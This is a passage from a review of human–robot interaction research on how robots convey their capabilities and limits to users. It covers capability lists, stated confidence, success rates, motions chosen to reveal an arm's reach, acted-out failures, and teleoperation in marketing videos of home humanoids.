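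Participants relied heavily on this list. Six of them wanted to redo or revise their programs after reading it, and one checked it after a single instruction before planning the next. This feedback came much earlier than in Robo-Blocks, where people could finish a whole story before testing any part of it. But the list could reveal only misunderstandings between the user and the software. The study used no real or simulated robot, so participants couldn't find out whether a robot told to "grab the groceries" could lift the bag.

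Unlike P02, who had expected too much of Misty, several people in the Tabula study were wary of overestimating the robot. Eight questioned whether it could or should know enough about its surroundings for the software to fill in objects and actions. Four felt that it was up to them to make the room match the program. One said that if the robot assumes a container is there, "it's your responsibility" to make sure it is.

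Stegner and colleagues connect these attitudes with misperceptions of what robots can do, since they had designed Tabula assuming that the robot could reason about the world. But the cautious participants arguably had the better mental model, because Tabula chose the cabinet from a ready-made dictionary of which containers were in which rooms. If somebody had removed the cabinet, the dictionary would still have listed it. Some participants also credited the robot with decisions that the tablet software had made, which is an easy mistake when the software plans for the robot.

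The researchers recommend telling users explicitly how autonomous the robot is and training them on what it can sense, plan and do. P02 wanted something similar. In both studies, people were unsure how much the robot knew about the room, and they could not have learned this from a list of its movements.

### Early limits and free invention

P09 was not convinced that people should learn a robot's limits at the start. The story had changed once the limits became clear, but P09 called knowing them early a "double-edged sword" and thought that during brainstorming "sometimes it's good to not have those stipulations". Someone who starts with a list of 12 gestures may think only of gestures.

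Research on creativity gives this worry only limited support. Damadzic, Winchester and colleagues (2022), in *(Re)thinking outside the box*, combined 111 studies and found that, overall, constraints were associated with more creativity. However, results varied between studies, and Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg, in *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints*, point out that researchers use "constraint" for quite different things, including rules, tight deadlines and shortages of money. A tight deadline is very different from a robot that can't hear, so the average is weak evidence about whether P09 would have written a better or worse story if the limits had been clearly visible.

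Ideas that a robot cannot carry out can also be valuable to designers. *Personal Narratives in Technology Design* describes how older adults, unprompted, made up situations in which a robot could help them, and argues that these gave roboticists useful information about what to build. An hourly alarm is a good suggestion for the designers of Robo-Blocks, who could add a timer block, but it is less useful to someone who has 20 minutes to get a program running. The best time to mention a limit therefore depends on whether the user is helping to design a future robot or trying to use the current one.

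As a compromise, Sato and colleagues suggest that the system check the robot's abilities each time the user introduces a new behaviour or a new condition for responding, warn about a possible mismatch, and let the user decide whether to carry on. For example, if someone writes that Misty sees Sam come home and waves, the system could warn that Misty can wave but has no way of seeing Sam, and offer to start the wave when somebody presses a button on the computer. The user could accept this, or keep the original line because they care more about the story. Sato and colleagues also suggest letting users change the balance between inventing and checking as they go, which would help anyone who finds a warning after every sentence as discouraging as a list of limits at the start.

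They have not tested any of this, and the check would have to be more reliable than the model's hints. GPT-4o had the list of blocks in its instructions and still referred to one that didn't exist, so asking it whether an idea is possible could produce the same mistake. Some of the same researchers have built checks that do not rely on the user's judgement. *RoboCritics* (2026) describes a system that looks for collisions and excessive joint speeds in a robot program written by a language model, before the robot runs it. But those checks need a finished program, and P09 needed an answer much sooner. Comparing each new idea with a fixed list of blocks could have caught the hourly alarm while it was still one line in a story, and P09 could then have changed it, dropped it or kept it as a request for the next version.

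## Experiments with spoken and written statements of capability

Unlike the Robo-Blocks study, *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group that got no description of the robot. The researchers asked 120 people to order food from a robot waiter, which told some of them in advance what it could do, told others only after a misunderstanding, and never told the rest.

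### A waiter that announces its limits

The waiter was ARI, a humanoid robot 1.6 metres tall that worked in a kitchen laboratory without a hidden operator. Each participant visited three times. On the first visit they only had to behave as they would in a restaurant. On the second, they were hungry after a stressful day, and on the third they also had to order for two friends, a vegan and someone who couldn't eat gluten.

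When the robot noticed a problem, it apologised to people in the comparison group and carried on. With the group that got explanations afterwards, it also said what it had understood and what it had expected. With the group that got explanations in advance, it began by saying that its job was to seat guests and take their orders. It warned people that it might misunderstand them and asked them to repeat themselves if it did. The sample script also has the line "I work best, if we stick to the conversation flow." The language model GPT-4 composed the robot's actual lines from written instructions, so people may not all have heard the same words.

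Reimann and colleagues excluded seven people, mostly because of technical problems, and compared the remaining 113 on their ratings after the first visit.

| Average rating | No explanation | Explanation afterwards | Explanation in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (5-point scale) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Willingness to use the robot again (5-point scale) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Ease of use (5-point scale) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
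| Trust in its performance (7-point scale) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |

People who heard the advance explanation enjoyed the visit more than people who heard none, and were more eager to use the robot again. Their ratings of ease of use and trust were not reliably higher. Explaining afterwards made no significant difference to the ratings.

The paper reports a significant difference in willingness to use the robot again, but the F value it prints, 1.48, can't be right. F compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, and in groups of this size it has to reach about 4 to be significant. The printed averages and spreads imply an F of about 5.3, so the difference is probably real and 1.48 a misprint. The printed F for enjoyment is 5.15, while the averages imply about 10, but either value would be significant.

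More seriously, the groups differed in their experience with social robots. Only three of the 37 people who heard the explanation in advance were completely unfamiliar with them, compared with 11 of the 40 who heard no explanation and 13 of the 36 who heard it afterwards. Experience made little difference to the ratings of people who heard no explanation, so it may not account for the extra enjoyment. But three people are too few to show how an advance explanation affects beginners, who need it most.

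### What the diners learned

The best clues to what participants learned are in how they talked to ARI. They didn't have to say what the robot could or couldn't do. They rated how well they felt they understood its behaviour, but the paper's table of results leaves those ratings out.

People in the advance group used more words each time they spoke. They averaged 4.6 words on the first visit and 8.2 on the third, compared with 3.9 and 6.9 for the comparison group. They were less likely to make a bare request such as "Pizza", and more likely to explain what they needed and ask what the restaurant had. Reimann and colleagues think this shows people were confident that the robot could handle a conversation. If they are right, the announcement made people's expectations more accurate, because the robot could handle one.

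The longer sentences have other possible explanations. The sample script asks guests to stick to the conversation flow, which seems unlikely to make them talk more. They may just have been copying the robot, which had opened with a long and polite speech. They were also more used to robots.

People's reactions when the robot failed to hear them are better evidence. The researchers watched recordings of the five lowest-rated interactions in each group. People who had heard no explanation looked confused and waited. People in the advance group repeated themselves, as the robot had asked, often with visible frustration. They seem to have used this single instruction, which was easy to remember and apply.

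In a random sample of ten interactions from each group, people started talking before the robot was listening eight times in the comparison group, twice in the group given explanations afterwards, and never in the group given explanations in advance. This looks like a real gain in understanding, but it isn't clear how people would have learned when the robot listens, because that information isn't in the sample script.

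The study provides little evidence about whether people got the food they wanted. Among those same lowest-rated interactions, two of the five in the comparison group ended with a complete and correct order, compared with four of five in the advance group and all five in the group that got explanations afterwards. These fifteen interactions were chosen because people disliked them, so they can't show whether the groups differed overall.

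### Before the failure or after it

Explanations after a failure may have done badly here for reasons that had little to do with timing. The robot misheard that group more often, with seven serious misunderstandings in the sample of ten interactions against three in the comparison group. It could also explain only the problems it detected, so when its microphone picked up nothing, it stayed silent and the diner had to guess what was wrong.

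The robot also explained some problems that didn't matter. When one diner asked it to be quick, the speech recognition added "find 500" to the end of the request. The robot said it would hurry, then asked the diner to clarify "find 500". The diner would not otherwise have known that anything had gone wrong.

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations given before and after a failure, using videos of a robot collecting parts for gearbox kits. An experimenter emptied the screw bin, moved it, or put the tray for the finished kit out of reach. The 186 participants rated the robot as more intelligent and trustworthy when it explained a problem before attempting the step that would fail, and they found those explanations easier to understand and better timed.

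But the early and late explanations had different content. After a failure, the robot might say that it could not pick up a screw because it couldn't detect one. Before a failure, it named the condition that had gone wrong and said which step this would prevent. A worker who is told that the bin is empty can refill it, but might check the camera first if told only that the robot can't detect a screw. Viewers may therefore have preferred the early explanations because they were more informative, rather than because they came earlier. To separate the effects of timing and content, the robot would have to give the same reason before and after the failure, and viewers would have to choose a remedy as well as rate the explanation.

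Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010), in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, tested a warning that a robot gives when someone makes a request. Their 317 online participants read about Chris, who has a knee injury and asks a robot for a Coke. In some versions the robot simply agrees, and in others it adds that "it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas". In most versions it then brings a Sprite.

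The warning reduced the damage that this mistake did to people's opinions, and it also changed how difficult they thought the task was for the robot. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy), people who had read the warning rated the task 2.4 and the others rated it 2.8, a small shift in the right direction. The robot's words may not have been the only cause, because in the story with the warning the narrator also mentioned that several cans had confused the robot. Participants didn't have to predict which drink would arrive.

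The warning about Coke is more useful than ARI's, whatever its effect on people's opinions, because Chris could respond by telling the robot to look for the red can or by asking for water. A diner who hears that a robot may misunderstand people can't tell which sentences it will get wrong, and can only wait for a mistake and then repeat what they said.

### Applying a stated limit

In a 2020 study, Hindemith and colleagues tested whether people could use what a robot's designers had told them. To teach the robot, Johnny, the name of an object, the user had to greet it, tell it to learn an object, hold a printed marker on the object up to its camera, and say, for example, "This is a cup," in that order.

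One group of the 122 online participants first watched a video about Johnny's parts and limits. One caption reads, "Johnny is only capable of recognizing the black markers." A second group saw a live display next to the films of the robot, showing its camera picture, the words it had recognised and what it was doing. A third group got both and a fourth got neither. Everyone watched three films in which a user made a mistake, and tried to explain what had gone wrong. In one, the user failed to point the marker at the robot. In another, the user said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup". In the last, the user named the cup before showing it.

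The video alone helped people explain the mistake with the marker but not the other two, although it had covered the relevant limits. The display alone didn't help, and may have made things worse. The group with both gave more correct explanations across the three films than any other group.

This is a much harder test than a rating, and the pattern makes sense. Anyone who knows that the robot needs a marker can see in the film that the marker faces the wrong way. The wrong sentence is harder to catch because it means the same as the right one, and a viewer has to remember that Johnny accepts only exact phrases. When Johnny couldn't interpret a sentence, the display showed it in a red speech bubble. People who had watched the video would know why it was red, but others might have blamed the microphone.

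The experiment's task was still easier than making a real request. Johnny announced that something had gone wrong, so participants only had to find the cause. Someone about to instruct a robot has no such prompt to think about its limits.

### Success rates and failure cases

A robot can recognise an object, have the right action for it, and still drop it. Sheidlower and colleagues included success rates and failure descriptions in their prediction experiment to address this problem. They recruited 112 people online for the experiment and also ran a shorter study in person.

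One of the online tasks was to move a green bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. A participant might see any combination of four facts about it:

- **Estimated success rate:** the robot expects to succeed one time in five, or 20%.
- **Estimated failure case:** it may try to pick up something that is not the tea.
- **Success rate on a related task:** it has put a can of soup in the refrigerator four times out of five, or 80%.
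- **Failure case on a related task:** it once grasped the can and then stopped before putting it away.

Only the estimated success rate improved people's predictions. The related task may not have helped because it was often misleading. For the tea, anyone who judged the robot by the soup would have been confident and wrong. Three members of the laboratory had independently matched the tasks by the skills they needed, but in eight of the 16 pairs, one task had a success rate above 50% and the other below. Someone who predicted success whenever the related task had a rate above 50%, and failure otherwise, would have been right only about 49% of the time.

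Even so, 84% of participants agreed afterwards that the success rate on a related task was useful, slightly more than the 79% who said so of the estimated rate. One participant called real data "tangible evidence of its reliability", although the data was from a related task involving soup.

Even with the estimated rate, people were right only 61.9% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always guessed "success". They would have been right about 76% of the time if they had predicted success for every task with an estimated rate above 50% and failure for the rest.

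Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure, even though "neutral" is a reasonable answer for a robot that fails one time in five. If participants had understood the rates but cautiously answered "neutral" for a third of the tasks with rates above 50%, they would have scored about 62%, almost exactly the published result. The experiment can't distinguish people who misread the numbers from people who read them correctly but answered cautiously. Asking "Will it succeed, yes or no?" could have separated the two groups.

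The rates were also less precise than they looked. Four successes in five attempts is 80%, but a robot with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99% could plausibly produce that result. One participant said that anything below 70% "felt iffy", and with only five attempts, one more failure would lower the rate from 80% to 60%. The number of attempts appeared next to the percentage, but participants could easily have skipped it.

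Failure cases did not help people predict success, but a test of yes-or-no predictions was unlikely to show their value. In the researchers' example, someone who knows that the robot might drop a vase can stand ready to catch it, whether the chance of a drop is 10% or 40%. A fairer test would measure whether people prepared for the right failure.

Participants also said what else they would want to know. The most common request, from 38 people, was for more of the same four facts. Others asked about the robot's strength and dexterity, whether it could detect colours and movement, how quickly it worked, how serious a failure could be and whether it could recover from one. Thirteen wanted its actual record on the exact task, and eight wanted to watch it attempt the task several times.

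In the in-person study, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. They asked about similar things, but their worries were more concrete. They wanted to know how much space the arm would take up, and one thought about what a dropped can would do to a ceramic tile floor. They made no predictions, so the study didn't measure accuracy. It suggests that people standing next to a robot want a list to cover what it might break as well as what it can do.

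### Acting on a stated level of confidence

People often only need to decide whether to let a robot work on its own, which doesn't always require a precise prediction. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) studied this decision with a simulated robot and 155 online participants. The robot had to cross a map that showed only the area around it and the places it had already explored. Participants could switch at any time between driving the robot and letting it drive itself. The run ended if the robot fell into a crater.

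In some runs, a line of text above the map stated the robot's confidence in one of five grades, for example "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The robot calculated its grade from 100 simulated practice runs. When the grade was accurate, significantly fewer runs ended in a crater than when there was no statement. People drove more themselves when the grade was "bad" or "very bad", and left more of the driving to the robot when it was "good" or "very good".

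They also abandoned more runs, but in many cases this was the right choice, so it need not mean that the statements just made them timid. Participants began each run with five bonus points and lost all five if the robot hit a crater, or three if they gave up. If the robot would succeed with probability *p*, letting it drive left them with 5*p* points on average, which is less than the two they kept by giving up when *p* is below 40%. (They could also drive by hand, losing a tenth of a point per move.) Confidence reports can also help people get more done, as well as avoid losses. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a related experiment with a simulated delivery robot, in which supervisors who received two kinds of confidence report completed more deliveries than other supervisors.

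Conlon and colleagues found that accurate statements did not significantly raise trust, although how well the robot drove had a large effect on it. In their experiment, a short statement changed what people did but hardly changed their opinion of the robot. For anyone who wants the robot used well, this is a much better result than the one for ARI, whose announcement raised enjoyment, but researchers did not test what people knew.

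Some participants had a robot that picked its grade at random, and people tended to follow the grade whether or not it was accurate. A confident statement from a robot that judges its own ability poorly could therefore be worse than no statement. The experiment also used short tasks on a simple map, and participants had taken a quiz on the instructions, including what each grade meant, which a visitor to a restaurant wouldn't have done.

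### Length, wording and menus

There is little research on how long a capability list should be. Nobody seems to have compared how many impossible requests people make after seeing longer and shorter lists for the same robot. The nearest evidence comes from Johnny's video. Viewers were more likely to mention the microphone when asked about the robot's parts, but they did not name more of its abilities. Hindemith and colleagues suspect that there was too much to take in. The order may also have mattered, because each part of the video described the hardware before explaining what it was for.

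They chose a video because Cakmak and Takayama had found that a video worked better than a manual or a tutorial for people learning to teach a robot. That result might not apply to a list that people consult while they plan. It is hard to find one fact in a video, and a spoken announcement can't be consulted again once the robot has made it.

The wording of limits has not been tested any better. The script for Johnny's video avoided suggesting that the robot "hears" the user and instead described a microphone that processes speech. This is sensible if human-like words encourage people to expect human abilities, but every viewer got the technical wording, so there was nothing to compare it with. Participants who explained all three mistakes did rate Johnny as less human-like than those who explained none. Seeing Johnny as a machine may have helped them find the mistakes, but the effect could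 also have run the other way.

In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024), 24 people watched a robot fail in person. They preferred spoken explanations to non-verbal and visual ones because speech was more humanlike. A robot with a pleasant voice could lead listeners to assume it has abilities it lacks, even when it is explaining a limit.

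Menus have slightly more support. In *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021), people without a computing background programmed a simulated robot on a screen. Each behaviour consisted of an action and the conditions that triggered it, such as whether the robot could see a person. Programming the robot this way improved people's knowledge of how it worked, and those who knew more were better at getting it to do what they wanted.

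The interface is partly a menu of what the robot can sense, which at least one user did not understand from the description in Robo-Blocks. But the improvement could have come from practice at programming rather than from seeing the options, and people who learn quickly may also be better at handling a robot for other reasons. Researchers still need to test a simple menu without the programming, and an augmented-reality version that could show each action next to the object it applies to.

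### Which actions exist, and which will work

A list suits facts that stay the same from one request to the next, such as that ARI seats people and takes orders, or that Johnny recognises only markers. One sentence can state such a fact completely, and people used the fact about markers when they could see that it applied. They had more trouble with facts they had to remember at the right moment, such as the exact sentence Johnny needed. For these, a list worked better alongside a display that showed when the rule mattered.

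Listing which objects an action will work on is much harder. A list for the robot with the soup and the tea would probably have a single entry, "puts things in the refrigerator". That entry would be true, but it would cover both a can that the robot put away four times out of five and a bottle that it put away only once. Splitting the entry in two would help with those objects, but the user might next ask the robot to put away a carton of milk. The robot needs to estimate its chance of success with the carton when the user asks, and tell the user before it starts.

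## Experiments with preset and demonstrated motions

Designers can also show people an action instead of describing it, as two Robo-Blocks participants suggested. Social and consumer robots often come with preset motions, such as a wave or a dance.

A preset motion is essentially a recording. An animator poses the robot at several moments, or somebody guides its arm by hand, and the software stores the joint angles and a time for each pose. On playback, the software fills in the angles between the stored poses and the motors follow them. Sensors in the joints check that the arm has reached the right position, but the process needs no information about the room, so the robot will wave even if nobody is there.

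Someone who watches the wave learns that the shoulder and elbow can move that way, at that speed, with nothing in the hand, but not whether the robot noticed them. A recorded grasp is more misleading. If the cup stands exactly where it stood during the recording, the robot picks it up just as a robot that can see cups would. To tell the difference, the user has to move the cup ten centimetres and play the motion again. If the robot is only replaying the recording, its hand will close where the cup used to be.

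People can enjoy a robot's small repertoire without overestimating what it can do. A reviewer for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) lived for two weeks with Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and found it did little besides walk around, bark and perform a few tricks. It still charmed the reviewer and almost everyone else who met it. A high rating from any of them would not have shown whether they understood the dog's abilities or misjudged them.

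### Three reaches and a boundary

What people learn from several motions depends on who chose them and why. Suppose a robot arm stands at the edge of a table, and three lines of marks run from it to the left, straight ahead and to the right, each with ten marks 10 cm apart. The arm can reach 80 cm ahead but only 50 cm to either side, so it can reach 18 of the 30 marks.

A user who has seen nothing guesses 60 cm in every direction, then watches three reaches and revises the guess.

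| What the user has seen | Assumed reach (left, ahead, right) | Reachable marks ruled out | Unreachable marks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60, 60, 60 cm | 2 | 2 |
| Three reaches ahead, to 60, 70 and 80 cm | 80, 80, 80 cm | 0 | 6 |
| One full reach along each line | 50, 80, 50 cm | 0 | 0 |
| One full reach along each line, and the user allows 10 cm extra | 60, 90, 60 cm | 0 | 3 |

The arm can make all three reaches ahead, but showing them raises the number of mistakes from four to six because the user assumes that the arm reaches equally well in every direction. All six are now overestimates, which lead to impossible requests. With one reach along each line, the user makes fewer mistakes than before, even when they add 10 cm to everything.

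This works only if the user believes that each reach went as far as the arm could go. If the robot stopped at 50 cm on the left because the cup was there, the user learns that it can reach at least 50 cm, but not whether it can reach 60 cm. To find the maximum, the user needs to know how the demonstrations were chosen or see the robot fail. A preset library normally offers neither, because the manufacturer fills it with motions that work.

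### Choosing reaches that correct the user

In *Show Me What You Can Do*, Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2021) developed a program that chooses a robot's demonstrations by keeping track of what the viewer probably believes. They call the method reachability-expressive motion planning.

For each point *x* on the table, *f*(*x*) is 1 if the robot's hand can reach it and 0 if it can't. The program also keeps a number *b*(*x*) between 0 and 1 for how likely the viewer thinks it is that the hand can reach *x*. At the start, *b* is the same everywhere. After each demonstration, the program updates it:

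new *b*(*x*) ∝ old *b*(*x*) × e^(−γ*d*(*x*))

Here *d*(*x*) is the squared distance from *x* to the nearest place the hand went, and γ controls how far the viewer generalises from what they saw. If γ is 100 per square metre, a point on the hand's path keeps its full weight, one 10 cm away keeps 37%, and one 20 cm away keeps about 2%. Under this model, viewers therefore assume that places far from every movement are out of reach, as the user in the table example had to.

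To choose the next movement, the program looks for the one with the lowest cost:

cost = α Σ e^(β(*b*(*xᵢ*) − *f*(*xᵢ*))) + (1/λ) Σ ‖*ξᵢ₊₁* − *ξᵢ*‖²

The first sum covers every place *xᵢ* that the hand passes through, and the second penalises large jumps between one arm position, *ξᵢ*, and the next. The constants α, β and λ set how much each part matters. The movement must also end at a chosen target and avoid collisions. If β is 5, passing through a spot adds 0.61α to the total when the viewer already thinks it is 90% likely to be reachable, but only 0.01α when they think it is 10% likely. The movements with the lowest totals therefore go where the viewer doubts the robot can go.

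The rule can directly correct only underestimates, because *f*(*x*) is 1 everywhere the hand can go. Gao and colleagues say that it also keeps the hand away from places where the viewer expects too much, but a viewer who thinks the robot can reach the far corner has to notice that the hand never goes there.

They tested the method online with 202 people and three simulated arms. Two were simple arms with two links, one with equal links and one with a longer first link. The third was the right arm of PR2, a research robot. For each arm, participants watched four demonstrations of one kind:

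- **Belief-based:** the program updated its model of the viewer after every movement.
- **Static:** the program never updated the model, so the arm simply moved efficiently to each target.
- **Traversal:** the hand visited one new spot after another across the area it could reach.

Participants then looked at 36 marked points (25 for PR2) and picked those they thought the hand could reach. Gao and colleagues scored the overlap by dividing the number of points that were both picked and reachable by the number that were picked, reachable or both. For example, someone who picks 12 points when the robot can reach 10, and gets 8 right, scores 8 out of 14, or 57%.

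Scores were on average 65% higher after the belief-based demonstrations than after the static ones, and 32% higher than after the traversal ones. These are relative differences, so a score of 40% after static demonstrations would correspond to 66% after belief-based ones. The statistical tests treat each person's results for three arms as coming from three different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are, but the differences in accuracy are large enough to remain convincing despite this.

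This is good evidence about mental models, because people judged points one by one instead of saying how well they understood. But it doesn't show how much they learned from watching. Nobody judged points before the demonstrations, and every group saw some demonstrations, so the experiment can only compare one kind of demonstration with another.

### From the right boundary to the right cup

Participants next cleared a table with the arm they had just watched. The person and the robot took turns picking up four objects, two of which the robot couldn't reach. To finish in two rounds and earn the full two points, the person had to take both of the out-of-reach objects. Otherwise the robot would end up idle and the team would score zero.

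People who saw the belief-based demonstrations earned significantly more than those who saw the static ones, but not significantly more than those who saw the hand traverse its area. Across all participants, the accuracy of their estimates correlated with their score at 0.203, so accuracy accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores.

The task may explain much of this. A person who chose at random would take the right two objects a quarter of the time. The score also depended on only four spots on the table, so someone could be wrong about most of the boundary and still get a perfect score. A longer task with objects all over the table would be a fairer test of how much it helps to know the robot's reach. Still, the experiment goes further than most in this field, since it measured what people did with the robot as well as what they believed about it.

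Participants also rated how easy it was to tell where the hand could reach. They tended to prefer the static demonstrations to the traversal ones, although they had judged the arm's reach more accurately after the traversal. Perhaps a smooth movement towards a target seems easier to understand than a hand wandering over the table. The correlation between this rating and people's accuracy was only 0.109. The correlation between what people said about relying on the robot and what they did was weaker still, at 0.019. A designer who went by ratings would still have picked the belief-based demonstrations, which were both the best liked and the most informative, but would have wrongly ranked the static demonstrations above the traversal ones.

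Reach is also unusually easy to demonstrate. The test took place on a flat surface, and a hand that can reach two nearby points can usually reach the points between them. Grasping is harder to demonstrate. A robot that can pick up a mug and a bowl may fail with a wine glass, and there is no obvious sense in which the glass lies between the other two. Gao and colleagues suggest extending the method to other abilities, but this would require a model of which objects people consider similar.

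### Acting out a failure

Because the belief-based method shows only successes, viewers must infer the limits. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had a robot show a limit directly by acting out a task it couldn't do.

Kwon and colleagues use the example of a cup that is too heavy for the robot to lift. If the robot just reaches for the cup, takes hold and stops, an onlooker may not know whether it was trying to lift the cup, push it or only touch it. Their solution is to show the attempted lift with the rest of the arm. The hand stays on the cup while the elbow rises, much as a person's shoulders heave when they pull at a suitcase that won't move.

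Suppose *x_f* is the position where the hand gets stuck and *x_d* is where it should have gone. The program searches for the sequence of arm positions *ξ* that minimises

*c*(*ξ*; *x_f*, *x_d*) + (1/λ) Σ ‖*ξₜ₊₁* − *ξₜ*‖²

while keeping the hand at *x_f* throughout and avoiding collisions. The second part keeps the movement smooth, as in Gao's method. The first part, *c*, compares the movement of the elbow, shoulder and base with the movement the hand should have made, *x_d* − *x_f*. For each of these body parts it adds

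−‖*v*₁‖ ‖*v*₂‖ (cos θ)^*k*

where *v*₁ is the movement of the body part, *v*₂ is the missing movement of the hand, and θ is the angle between them. A large movement in the right direction lowers the cost most. Kwon and colleagues set *k* to 3 for the motions in their experiments. An elbow that moves 60 degrees off course then gets an eighth of the credit it would get for moving the same distance in the right direction, because cos 60° is ½.

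Two more obvious methods gave confusing results. When the program copied the joint angles of a successful lift, the elbow went down instead of up. When it made each body part copy that part's motion in a successful push, the robot swung to the left. People watching a lift apparently need to see something go up, regardless of how the elbow would move in a real lift.

Kwon and colleagues then varied the speed of the motion and the number of attempts. Sixty people compared different speeds, and 58% of them gave the top ranking to a fast attempt followed by a slower return. Another 60 found the goal and the problem clearer when the robot made the attempt three times instead of once. These participants already knew what the robot was trying to do, so they were judging how well the motion expressed this rather than working it out from the motion.

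In the main experiment, 120 new people watched videos of a simulated PR2 and had to work out what it could not do. Each person saw one of five impossible tasks: lifting a heavy cup, opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle, or pushing an immovable shelf forwards or sideways. Half saw the robot act out the attempt three times. The other half saw it go to the point of failure, back away and return, also three times.

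When people were asked to pick the robot's goal from four options, 95% of those who saw the attempts chose correctly, compared with 60% of those who saw the plain repeated failures. The improvement was largest for the two pushing tasks. Most people guess that a robot reaching for a cup is trying to lift it, but a robot's hand resting against a shelf could be there for many reasons.

People were less sure why the robot had failed. The wrong answers included a mechanical fault, not knowing how to do the task and waiting for permission. After plain repeated failures, the true cause came 3.02nd on average in people's rankings, no better than if they had ordered the options at random. After the attempts, it came 1.98th. This is a real improvement, but many people must still have put another cause first. (Some rating questions also offered "not strong enough", which Kwon and colleagues accept as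 a fair description of a robot with a cup it can't lift.)

Participants also rated the version that made attempts as more trustworthy and a better teammate than the other version, and they were more willing to work with it again. Both versions had failed at the same task, so the extra trust can't reflect a difference in what the robots could lift or push. It may instead reflect the benefit of a clear goal, which makes a robot easier to help.

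Kwon and colleagues hoped that people who understood a failure would make better predictions about other tasks, but they didn't test this. Someone who has watched the robot's elbow heave as it tries to lift a full saucepan should doubt that it can lift a full bucket, but may not know whether it can lift a half-full saucepan. Researchers could test such predictions by showing people one attempt and then asking whether the robot could lift several new objects of different weights.

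The method also covers only tasks in which the hand can't move something to where it should go. Kwon and colleagues say that it can't express failures of grasping or perception. A robot can strain against a locked door, but it has no equivalent movement for failing to notice a guest, which is the kind of limit P02 ran into in the Robo-Blocks study. But the program takes only between half a second and a few seconds to produce an attempt, so a robot could make one as soon as it detected that it was stuck. A manufacturer could also store some attempts in a preset library, so that a user could pick "lift a full saucepan" and see the limit of the arm's strength before asking the robot to make dinner.

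### Motions compared with lists and previews

Gao and colleagues compared three ways of moving, and Kwon and colleagues compared two ways of failing. Neither experiment compared motions with a written list, a menu of preset motions or a simulated preview, so a designer can use the results to choose between demonstrations but not to decide whether to use demonstrations at all. For showing reach, a line drawn on the table might work as well as four carefully planned movements and take less time.

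Unlike both experiments, a menu also lets the user choose what to watch. Gao's program picks the movements that the viewer most needs to see. A user with a menu may pick a motion that teaches them little, such as the dance. Even a user who wants to learn can't easily find the motions that would correct their mistakes, because they don't know what the mistakes are.

A direct comparison would need one robot and several groups of people, with each group shown a capability list, a preset menu, a preview or nothing. Everyone would then consider the same new requests, and the researchers would count the impossible ones people made and the possible ones they avoided. It would be worth adding a group that watches motions the robot picks, to separate the value of watching motions from the value of selecting them well.

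### What a publicity video demonstrates

Most people first see a home robot in a video, and the person who chose what to demonstrate also wants to sell the robot. According to Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), the footage is usually real but rarely shows what a robot can do unaided on an ordinary day.

Real footage can be nearly worthless as evidence if a company chooses which attempt to show. Suppose a viewer thinks a robot is equally likely to fold shirts successfully 90% or 20% of the time. One success in an unplanned test should make the viewer 82% confident that it is the better robot. But if the company filmed ten attempts and published the best one, even the worse robot would have produced a good video 89% of the time, so the same footage should raise the viewer's confidence only from 50% to 53%.

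A person may also be controlling the robot remotely. The NESS (2025), a science blog, recommends asking of every demonstration whether the robot is acting autonomously, following a program or being controlled by a remote operator. If an operator is in control, the operator does the seeing and planning, and the video shows that the robot's body is good enough for a trained person to do the job through it. This shows more than a preset motion does, because the operator responds to where the dishes actually are, but it isn't evidence about the robot's own software.

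Viewers often can't find out which kind of demonstration they are watching. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) surveyed ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from the company Figure, were labeled as showing an autonomous robot. One more had partial labels, five gave no indication, and Token Runner could not check the last. None indicated when a person was steering. The sample is tiny and a label is only the maker's claim, but labels would be easy to add.

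An event can create a false impression of a robot even if nobody makes a claim about that robot. Tesla's *The Future of Autonomy Visualized* (2025) invited people to a Miami showroom in December 2025 to explore the "digital mind" that guides its cars and its humanoid, Optimus. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in Fortune that an Optimus handing out water bottles there raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. The movement would fit a remote operator taking off a headset, and it added to doubts about the robot's autonomy. The video can't establish whether someone was controlling the robot, but visitors to an exhibition about autonomy would have had good reason to assume that it was acting by itself.

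### What buyers of a home humanoid were told

In October 2025, 1X began taking pre-orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for the home that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal had already tried it. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes a passage in which NEO takes two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly topples over while closing a dishwasher, with a person in a virtual-reality headset controlling it. Merritt (2025) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO did none of the tasks in that test autonomously.

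1X is open about its use of human operators. Its product page, *NEO*, says that the robot "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a company expert to guide it through "any chore it doesn't know". It also says that early owners will get "basic autonomy", which will improve over time. A buyer can learn from these statements that some chores need a person, but not which ones, and the statements would still be accurate if NEO only knew how to open a door and fetch a bottle.

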